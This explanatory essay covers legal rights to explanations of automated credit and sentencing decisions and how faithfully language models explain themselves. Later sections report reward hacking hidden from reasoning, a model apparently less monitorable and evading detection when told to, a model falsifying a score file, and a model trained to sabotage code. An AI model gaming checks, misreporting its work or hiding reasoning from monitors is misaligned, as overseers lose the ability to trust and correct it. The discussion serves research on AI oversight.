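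*The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, by Ljubiša Metikoš and Jef Ausloos, examines how judges and data protection authorities applied these articles. Drawing on that study, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that courts generally did not require a detailed explanation of the individual result. An appeal court in Amsterdam and Austria's Federal Administrative Court both considered it enough to disclose how much weight the factors carried across all cases. Courts also accepted that a person did not need enough information to recalculate her score.

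### SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet

The EU Court of Justice, whose interpretations bind national courts, first considered who makes the decision. A German lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit bureau. When the applicant asked about the score, SCHUFA outlined its method but would not disclose the weights. It argued that it had only supplied a probability and that the lender had made the decision.

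The Court rejected this in December 2023. It held that a bureau that calculates a score itself makes an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise only the lender would have a duty to explain, and it could not give the applicant a useful answer because it did not know how the score was calculated. The Court solved this problem of many hands by placing the duty on the party that did know.

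In February 2025, the Court ruled on what the explanation must contain (case C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she could require Dun & Bradstreet to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be sufficient. It could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have altered the result, which is effectively a counterfactual explanation.

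The ruling favours Selbst and Powles on the main point, since the explanation has to concern what happened to this person's data. The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful, but it must also be concise. These requirements can conflict, because a concise account cannot include the complete sum for most real models. The Court did not say who should choose the counterfactual, so the bank could apparently still mention only the applicant's income.

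Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much she may see. Austrian law let companies refuse, as a general rule, whenever a trade secret was at stake, which the Court ruled out. The person may never see the formula, but the authority or court will, and it can question the company. How much this helps her depends on whether the authority has staff who can understand the model.

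The penalties are far larger than those for a defective American credit notice. An authority can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the person affected can sue for compensation.

The largest gap is still that Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a bank officer looks at the score but makes up his own mind, the article does not apply, and the company can argue that the duty to explain the logic does not either. After *SCHUFA*, an officer's signature at the end of the process is not enough to show that he made up his own mind. An authority would have to find out how often officers depart from the score, and experiments on human oversight suggest that in many cases they seldom do.

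### Two newer European rights

Two later provisions avoid some of this difficulty by also covering decisions in which a person takes part: Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive.

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | Organisation in charge of the data | Organisation using the system | Lender |
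| Which decisions | Significant ones based solely on automated processing | Significant ones based on a listed high-risk system, if the person thinks they harm her health, safety or rights | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data |
| What it must explain | The logic, its significance and its consequences | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The assessment, including the logic, risks and effects of the processing |
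| Right to human review | Usually | No | Yes |
| Applies from | May 2018 | Unclear: August 2026 or December 2027 | 20 November 2026 |

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, along with most of the AI Act. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or, for some, 2 August 2028. The delay may not cover Article 86, which is in the chapter on enforcement and remedies, separate from most of those duties. But the right exists only for high-risk systems, and an organisation could argue that no system legally counts as one until the postponed rules apply. People therefore can't rely on Article 86 with much confidence before December 2027.

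Article 86 is also the weakest of the three. It entitles a person to an explanation of the system's role in the decision, but not to have the decision reviewed. The AI Act sets fines for particular breaches but does not list Article 86 among them, so the consequences of violating it depend largely on national law.

Borrowers who are refused credit will mostly rely on the credit directive. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where no other EU law provides the right to an explanation, so Górski concludes that it does not cover credit scoring. The directive has a low threshold, since automated processing only has to be *involved* in the assessment. The lender must also let consumers give their point of view and ask for a review. Each member state must write these rules into national law and set its own penalties, which will vary by country.

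None of these laws defines "logic". As Górski points out, the word could cover anything from a remark that the bank used an AI system to a set of formulas showing how the model transformed each input.

### Secret scores in American courts

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Outside credit, people have mostly had to rely on the Constitution, which forbids government bodies from taking someone's liberty or property without due process of law. This requirement does not apply to private companies.

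Eric Loomis denied taking part in a drive-by shooting but pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two related charges. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison had seen a report in which COMPAS rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose formula the company kept secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. The court reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and records behind the score, and that the judge had other grounds and would have imposed the same sentence without it. It allowed judges to consider such scores as long as they did not determine the sentence, and it required every report to carry written warnings, including one that the formula's weights were secret.

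However, Loomis could not find out how much each answer had affected his score. The court accepted the judge's reasons in place of an explanation of the score. But an appeal court has no good way to tell whether a high score influenced a judge who sincerely believes it did not.

Houston's school district used students' test results to score how much each teacher had contributed to their learning, and it relied on the scores when it dismissed teachers. The SAS Institute, a software company, calculated the scores with a method it would not disclose. In May 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. He did not order the company to reveal its method, because he thought that if secrecy made a fair process impossible, the proper remedy was to stop using the scores for dismissals. The district settled that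 year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could verify.

The Houston approach places the consequences of secrecy on the public body that chose a secret system, whereas Loomis had to bear them himself. It carries less legal weight, however, because it came from a trial judge who never reached a final decision. The facts also differed, since the sentencing judge could also consider Loomis's criminal record and plea, while a low score could be the main evidence against a teacher.

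### Complex models and American lenders

Regulation B was written with points tables in mind, so lenders began to ask how it applied to machine learning. The CFPB answered in two circulars, one issued in May 2022 and the other *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023). The first warned that a lender could not use a complex model if this prevented it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding its own model would be no defence.

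The sample form in Regulation B has a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor reported that lenders that use AI often cannot rely on that list. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason, and the lender would have to say what about her purchases led to the cut.

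*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) reports that the bureau withdrew the circulars on 12 May 2025. The circulars only interpreted the law, so their withdrawal changed neither the Act nor Regulation B. A lender must still give specific reasons that accurately describe the factors it scored, and applicants can still sue. But the withdrawal removed the clearest official statement that lenders may not use a model too complex to explain, and lenders now have more room to argue that an approximate list from a method such as SHAP is good enough.

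Some states have tried to go further. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required organisations to give their main reasons for harmful AI decisions about jobs, housing, loans and other important matters, and to let people correct wrong data and appeal. The state postponed the law before it took effect. A later Colorado law, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Darapaneni and colleagues.

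### Górski's case for justification

Łukasz Górski, a legal scholar and computer scientist, thinks the applicant may have nothing she can use even if the bank obeys all these laws and sends her a list of factors with their weights. He calls such compliance a "regulatory fiction" because it meets the formal requirement without giving her any real power.

Górski's argument rests on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrives at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is how they defend it. A judge has to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, but nobody expects her to report which of her neurons fired or how her mind wandered during the hearing. In Górski's view, feature scores and surrogate models describe how a system reached its decision, as a report on the judge's neurons would, and do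 not justify it. He adds that a court cannot justify a ruling merely by noting that an expert it consulted said so, and that a bank should not be able to justify a decision merely by pointing to its scoring agency.

Górski would therefore read the existing right to an explanation broadly. A lender would have to present the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and a chain of reasoning that both the consumer and a supervisor could examine. Swartout's XPLAIN similarly kept the medical grounds for its rules so that a doctor could ask for them. Since 1979, French officials have also had to state the legal and factual grounds in writing when they refuse someone a permit or a benefit to which the law entitles her.

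There is reasonably good evidence that technical explanations confuse people. In studies by Górski and his colleagues, lawyers who saw the output of LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM were unsure how to interpret it, and tax lawyers found it unlike anything they normally worked with. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) reports that legal experts found explanations of a credit decision hard to understand and lacking in information. These participants were lawyers, not borrowers who had been refused credit, but there is little reason to think that borrowers would find the explanations easier to understand.

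*How should AI decisions be explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya et al., 2024) examines data protection, product safety and liability, and the duty of company managers to check the advice they receive. Each area calls for explanations with different properties, which makes it hard to satisfy the law with a single tool. Existing methods fall short in every area, particularly in faithfulness and in showing how certain an explanation is.

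*An Uninterpretable Right* makes the more radical criticism that rights to explanation are reassuring but misleading, because legal and machine reasoning are incompatible. If so, a better-written letter will not solve the problem. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* also questions whether organisations should use predictive systems at all to judge people who can choose how they act.

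### The case for the existing rights

Górski's criticism is strongest against two kinds of answer: a page of formulas and a bare statement that the bank used AI. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, which his article does not discuss, already excludes the page of formulas, and the bare statement would hardly describe the procedure a company had applied to someone's data. Without adopting a new term, the Court of Justice has moved European law some distance towards the usable explanation he wants.

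Even the plain American list can help applicants spot errors, since someone who has never missed a payment will see that "missed payment" is wrong. *Enabling contestation* makes a related argument for the right to an explanation when courts use AI. It treats the right as a substantive requirement that protects a litigant's ability to challenge a decision, rather than as mere procedure.

A duty to explain also affects which models lenders build. Górski cites research finding that banks tended to choose simpler models that were accurate enough, and that legal requirements were one of the main reasons firms adopted internal rules on explanation. He treats this as settling for the lowest common denominator. Anyone who shares Rudin's preference for readable models would consider it a success, and it benefits even customers who never ask for the reasons behind a decision.

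The greatest danger in asking for justification is that a bank can justify a refusal without revealing why it refused. The bank officer who defended the refusal by calling the applicant's debt a heavy burden did this. Górski suggests that a language model could write justifications from the facts of the case and the output of technical tools. He recognises that it might invent things, and proposes adding rules written by experts as a check. Even so, a system that writes persuasive arguments for decisions already made would make it easy to hide a bad rule. Regulation B protects against this by requiring that reasons describe the factors actually scored, and a duty to justify would need to keep that requirement.

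Despite the title of his article, Górski keeps the technical explanation, at least in principle, and wants a legal justification in addition to it. He doesn't specify what standard the justification should meet. An official who refuses a benefit can be wrong about the law that grants it, but nobody has a legal right to a bank loan, and a lender may turn away a customer for reasons that a court would find unconvincing.

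The credit directive sets part of a standard by requiring lenders to base their assessments on relevant and accurate information about a consumer's finances that is necessary and proportionate to the loan. Under guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, an organisation should also explain why it considers each kind of data relevant. The applicant could therefore ask why a missed payment should lower a newcomer's score by 20 points but not affect an existing customer's. The bank would need repayment records to answer her, and a printout of the formula would not contain them.

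## Explanations from language models

A language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It answers a question by predicting one token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. If a user asks why it gave an answer, the reply will read much like one of MYCIN's. But MYCIN printed a record of the rules it had applied, while a language model generates its explanation in the same way as any other text. The reasoning that some models write before they answer is better evidence of how they reached the answer, although it often omits things that influenced them. Researchers have also examined the internal activity of networks and found that some written explanations are false, but they can explain only a small part of that activity.

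### Asking the model afterwards

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They found that the model used two routes in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60, which gave a sum near 92. The other worked out only the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95.

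When the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They repeated their analysis on this conversation and found the same parallel routes behind the 95. The model had described the method children learn at school, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learns. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which mostly describe how people add. Its ability to add comes from gradual adjustments to its weights, which can produce any method that works. Because these processes are separate, the model can give the right answer but describe its method incorrectly.

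The model's reply is still a good justification, because anyone can follow the schoolbook method and confirm that the answer is 95. The difference matters more with a loan. If the bank replaced its formula with a language model that refused an applicant largely because of her postcode, the model might still cite her debt, as the bank officer did when defending the earlier refusal.

Training can also make a model's account of itself less accurate. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to seek high scores from a flawed automatic grader. Those researchers had also penalised the model during training for mentioning the grader's flaws, so when asked, it did not disclose that it was seeking high scores.

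Some of a language model's self-reports depend on what is happening inside the model. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked a model to pick a sport silently and then name it. Just before it answered, they detected an internal pattern linked to the word "soccer". When they replaced this with the pattern for "rugby", the model answered "rugby", so its report must have depended on that pattern. But naming a sport is much easier than listing everything that affected a decision, and a reader can't tell from the text alone whether a self-report depends on what happened inside the model.

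A court or regulator could use a language model's later explanation of a decision as a source of leads, but not as a record of the decision. If a bank asked its model a week later why an application was refused, it would usually have to supply the application and the decision as text. The model would then be giving reasons for the refusal described in that text, which a different model could also do.

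### Testing a chain of thought

A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought because this improves their results in subjects such as mathematics. The reasoning becomes part of the model's input as it is written, so it can affect the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. However, the network also performs many calculations to produce each token, and these need not appear in the text.

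Researchers usually don't know the true reasons for a model's answer, so they cannot simply compare them with the chain of thought. To get round this, they plant a reason themselves. They first give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the answer changes to C, they count the hint as having influenced the model, and they check whether the reasoning mentions it. The result is a rate:

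faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this kind of test in 2023, before companies began selling reasoning models. Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these changed the models' answers without appearing in the chains of thought.

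In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful chains of thought, which left out the hint, tended to be longer than faithful ones. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their chains of thought mentioned this in less than 2% of cases.

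Reasoning models may still explain their answers more faithfully than earlier models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a planted cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training.

### The 2026 measurements

Young extended the Anthropic test to 12 reasoning models with public weights. He gave each model 498 questions from two standard tests, one on 57 academic subjects and one on graduate-level science. Hints given in words changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, another language model, then judged whether the reasoning in each case acknowledged relying on the hint. By its judgments, the models did so in 69.7% of cases overall, and individual models' rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The number of parameters a model used had almost no relationship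 with its rate.

Young classified the same cases by a second method, which searched the reasoning for telltale phrases, such as "the professor believes", and counted any match as an acknowledgement. A panel of three other language models judged the cases with no match.

| What the hint told the model | Judged by Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
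| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data label lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer comes from a stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The gap is largest for the professor's opinion. A model can mention the professor and then claim to have worked out the answer independently, which would satisfy a phrase search but not a judge looking for reliance on the hint. The choice of method also changes the ranking of the models: Qwen3.5-27B came first under the phrase search and panel, with 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet 4, with 68.3%. Young compared the classifiers only with each other, not with human labels, so the study can't show which is more accurate.

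DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate was 39%, 59% and 75% in three studies. Young attributes the difference between his figure and Anthropic's partly to his more explicit hints, and also to possible changes in the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A single faithfulness rate is therefore of little use to a regulator unless the company quoting it also describes the test.

Young's comparison of the reasoning with the final answer matters more directly to the people affected by a decision. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, the figures were 93.0% and zero. If the bank used such a model and sent the applicant only the final answer, she could miss a reason the model had written a few lines earlier.

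### Is an incomplete account unfaithful?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue from studies like these that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint tests confuse an unfaithful account with an incomplete one, and that any description of a network's calculation in sentences has to leave things out. In their tests on multi-step questions, many of the chains of thought that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures, more than half of them in some models. Models also mentioned hints much more often when the researchers allowed more computation for each answer.

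This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a false statement, but a forum often needs the omitted information. The bank's chain of thought might describe the applicant's income and debt accurately but leave out her postcode. It would be incomplete rather than false, and she would still lack the fact she most needed for a complaint.

The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, yes again when the question is reversed, and give a plausible argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be a rationalisation. Reasoning models did better than others but were not entirely faithful.

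In other cases the reasoning may be sound but come too late to affect the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the internal activity of nine models to estimate when each one had settled on its answer. The most common mismatch was that a model kept writing out its reasoning after the answer was fixed, so a reader would see deliberation that had ended several paragraphs earlier.

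Models seem to rely more on their written reasoning when problems are harder. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that models with swapped reasoning traces still answered small arithmetic problems correctly, and that accuracy collapsed only on large ones. Some researchers conclude that a chain of thought is most trustworthy when the model can't do the task without it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found exceptions even then, although it tested only harmless behaviour in models with at most 31 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

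### Monitoring, and the decline in GPT-6 Astra

An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful, because it may mention a plan to cheat even if it omits half of the model's reasons. Companies have people or other programs read chains of thought for signs of misconduct, and researchers use "monitorability" to mean the chance that such a reader will detect a given behaviour. There is some evidence that chains of thought mention suspicious influences more often than ordinary ones. In Young's study, the stolen answer key had the highest rate of acknowledgement under Sonnet 4. He also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If lending models behaved the same way, their reasoning would be less likely to mention a postcode that improved their predictions than an obvious attempt at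 fraud.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites 2026 work by Guan and colleagues, which found most leading models fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had broadly deployed. The accompanying *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra was less monitorable than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and had more control over what it wrote there. The Stack quotes the model's longer technical document, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

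The finding rests largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, and Astra sometimes succeeded. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no evidence of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. The company was testing its own product, although it had little to gain by publishing such an unwelcome result. OpenAI concluded that researchers need to develop ways of auditing a model that go beyond reading its chain of thought.

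Researchers had expected something like this. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways training may damage it. For instance, a developer might accidentally let the chain of thought influence the model's grades. Deliberately penalising suspicious reasoning is also risky, because the model may produce more innocent-looking text while behaving the same way.

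Since monitorability can change from one model to the next, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers disclose it regularly. It sets out five successive conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work, with an indicator for each. If several indicators show a problem, the earliest failed condition marks where monitoring first failed. The proposal specifies what developers should report but lets them choose the tests, so that they can adopt better ones as they become available. A regulator would still have to compare the methods behind the figures, as Young's two classifiers show.

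One clear advantage of a saved chain of thought over an explanation given after a harmful decision is that the model wrote it before anyone complained. If a bank's record contains the sentence "applicants from this area are a poor risk", the bank has to account for it, and a court can question the people who chose and tested the model. If the record doesn't mention the area, that is only weak evidence that the area played no part. The court would also have to obtain the text, because many services show users only the answer or a summary.

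### Tracing the calculation inside

The analysis that showed the schoolbook explanation was false begins by finding units that a person can interpret. Individual neurons are seldom interpretable because of the distributed representations described earlier, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the effects of the model's neurons using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. To label a feature, they read the text that activated it. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas, and another to sums in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

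The researchers then calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the final output. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram with features as points and influences as arrows. A full graph is too complicated to read, so they removed the weak connections and grouped features with related meanings. For example, when the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed that "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

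The graph describes the imitation, so the researchers had to test the graph on the original model by changing the features there. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". For many of the saliency maps discussed earlier, no one tested whether they could predict what a change to the network would do. The way the researchers make the change guarantees that some effects inside the network will agree with the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the final output.

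One of their examples resembles a consultation with MYCIN. They described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right of her abdomen, and prompted the model for one more symptom to ask about. Its answer was visual disturbances. In the graph, her pregnancy and blood pressure activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication that was not mentioned in the prompt, and these activated features for its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the answer changed to loss of appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders that the model had represented as alternatives. Doctors using MYCIN could get this sort of information immediately by typing WHY, whereas here a team of specialists had to reconstruct it, even for a textbook case that they had chosen.

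The same method can check a chain of thought. Lindsey and colleagues compared a problem the model could solve, the square root of 0.64, with one it could not, the cosine of 23,423. For the square root, the graph matched the written steps. For the cosine, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. The last step of the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5. When the researchers told the model that someone had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4, the graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 and presenting the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When they suggested other final answers, the model's reasoning changed to reach them. A hint test can show that a hint influenced an answer, and this analysis also showed where the hint entered the working.

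### How much the graphs cover

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure does not measure how much of the model's behaviour they can explain. Even in the published successes, which the researchers call a biased sample, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Where the imitation network fails to reproduce the original's activity, the graph can show only that something is missing.

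The method also does not explain how the model directs its attention, the mechanism that moves information from one part of a text to another. It could not show, for example, why the model attended to the suggested answer of 4. That might be the most important question in a dispute over a biased decision.

### Words the model has not written

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Researchers can use it to look for internal patterns that make a model more likely to use a particular word later, whether or not the model ever does.

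At each layer of the network, and for each token in the text, the model holds a long list of numbers, h. The lens measures how a small change in these numbers would alter the corresponding numbers in the final layer, for the current token and all later ones. This is a gradient, as in a saliency map, but the researchers average it over a thousand different texts. The average, J, separates the words a pattern generally leads to from its effects in one particular text. To read the pattern, they calculate

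word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's table for converting the final layer into a score for every token, and softmax turns those scores into shares that add up to 1. The tokens with the highest scores form a short list that a person can read.

When the model processes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens shows "spider" partway through the calculation, although the word appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, which suggests that all four answers depend on one shared pattern.

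These patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed the most active ones, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on problems with several steps fell almost to zero. Its other abilities mostly do not use the patterns that the lens can read. When the researchers changed the pattern for "Spanish" to "French", for example, the model named the wrong language for a Spanish passage but continued it in perfect Spanish. A biased habit learned from millions of past texts might work in the same automatic way, so the lens could miss it.

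In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly meaningless.

Anthropic has used the lens in an audit. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, testers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false figures and "realistic" where it decided on the edit. Anthropic reads the second word as a probable sign that the model was trying to make the figures plausible. The words are suggestive, but "manipulation" is also an ordinary term for processing data. The altered file is better evidence of what the model did, and the words mainly help determine whether the edit was accidental.

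### Could this become evidence for regulators?

Lindsey and colleagues believe their methods could lead to audits that detect hidden reasoning, and Anthropic is optimistic that the lens can catch problems that other monitoring would miss. OpenAI's finding about Astra makes such audits more urgent. The best argument for them is that an outside expert could check the result. If a bank claimed its model ignored postcodes, the expert could look for features that represent the applicant's area, suppress them and see whether the decision changed, without relying on the bank's account or the model's.

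Models with known faults also provide some evidence. On ordinary programming requests, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" in a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code, and nothing similar in an unmodified model. Lindsey and colleagues also found features for the flawed grader's preferences in the model trained to score well with it. One odd habit this model had learned was adding a rhyme about the poem it had just written. Suppressing the features reduced the probability of this from about 48% to 12%.

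Most of the arguments that these methods are too partial appear in the researchers' own caveats. Lindsey and colleagues knew roughly what they were looking for in the chain-of-thought examples, and they acknowledge that this does not simulate a harder audit in which nobody has a strong suspicion. They also describe their diagrams as simplifications that depend on subjective choices. A reader commenting on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, suggested that the field may still only be able to match clusters of features roughly with types of thought, but was persuaded that the features are real.

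How much these limits matter depends on what the regulator has to decide. To certify that a model never penalises people for where they live, the regulator would need to check every way an area could affect a decision, and no current method comes close to making that possible. Popoola and Sheppard likewise argue that post hoc methods cannot certify equal treatment. A dispute about one refusal requires much less. If suppressing the features for an area turns the refusal into an approval, the applicant has good evidence that her address counted against her, even if most of the calculation remains unexplained. If the decision does not change, the bank still has not proved that her address played no part, because the model may represent the area in a way the expert did not find.

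A further difficulty is that most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, and outsiders can repeat the work only if they have the weights. Anthropic has published code for the lens and a demonstration on models with public weights. *J-Space*, an explainer on the Hugging Face website, reproduces a small example on one of these models. The regulator would need legal power to examine a private model, and staff who know how to do so.

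An investigator can often start with an easier counterfactual test, running the model again on the same application with a different postcode, several times if its answers vary. This test may miss the effect if other details also reveal where the applicant lives. For either test, the investigator needs the version of the model that made the decision and the complete text it received, including the bank's instructions. If the bank has since updated the model and kept only the refusal letter, neither test can establish what happened in her case.

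## Responsibility, records and audits

Even when a test shows what a system did, somebody still has to answer for the decision. Philosophers have argued since the 1990s about who should be responsible when a computer takes part in a decision, and some believe that a learning system can leave nobody to blame. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials avoided accountability for years, although the rule was simple enough to check by hand. With good records and enough access, auditors can find faults without inspecting a model's internal workings, but they rarely establish whether the decision about a particular person was right.

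### Four barriers to accountability

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding someone accountable for harm involving computers. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) revisited these barriers for systems that learn from data.

One barrier to accountability is the problem of many hands, which Bovens also described. Nissenbaum's example was the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. So many people were involved, from programmers to company executives, that it was hard to tell what each had contributed.

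Bugs are another barrier to accountability. If developers persuade everyone that software errors are unavoidable, a careless error looks like bad luck. People can also use the computer as a scapegoat, as when a bank clerk tells an applicant that "the computer refused you". The fourth barrier is ownership without liability. A software company may claim full ownership rights over its program while denying responsibility, often in the licence, for harm the program causes.

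Nissenbaum wanted clear standards of care for software, so that a forum could tell a careless error from one that careful developers might also have made. She also favoured strict liability for some kinds of software, which would give companies a reason to prevent harm even when nobody can identify the employee at fault.

### Can a learning system leave nobody responsible?

Nissenbaum's barriers make it hard to identify the people who are responsible. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that with learning machines there may be no responsible person to identify.

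His argument starts from the premise that it is fair to hold someone responsible only if she had control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could choose what to do about them. A manufacturer normally passes control of a machine to its operator by providing a manual that describes what the machine will do. Someone who burns down her house with an ordinary candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user expects a candle to explode.

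Matthias imagined a lift system in an office tower that uses a neural network to adapt to the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own settings since the sale and that nobody could have predicted this delay. The building's managers had even less control. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to blame either.

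Matthias did not think symbolic systems created a responsibility gap, because people can inspect and correct their stored rules. The gap appears with neural networks and widens when a system keeps learning in use. Such a system learns by trial and error, so its designer has to allow some errors. Matthias thought society would not give these machines up and would therefore have to change its moral practice and laws.

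Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. They argue that the manufacturer chose to sell a lift that it knew would make unpredictable mistakes, even if it did not choose the half-hour delay. Similarly, a dog's owner can be to blame for a bite without having foreseen whom the dog would bite. Matthias himself allowed, in a footnote, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. In another version of this reply, a machine has no right of its own to act. Anyone who uses one for her own purposes lends it her right to act and accepts responsibility before it starts.

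These replies work well when people could foresee the general kind of harm. They are weaker when a careful manufacturer has tested its product and given warnings, but the product still does something nobody had imagined.

Others divide the problem into four gaps: there may be nobody it is fair to blame; people may be unable to explain to one another what they did with a system's help; citizens may be unable to get an account from a public body; and engineers or managers may not recognise their duty to prevent harm. Matthias's argument mainly concerns blame. Accountability in Bovens's sense does not depend on blame, so a bank can owe an applicant an account, a correction and compensation even if none of its employees was at fault.

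### Blame for the nearest person

In practice, people often find someone to blame quickly. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operators of automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

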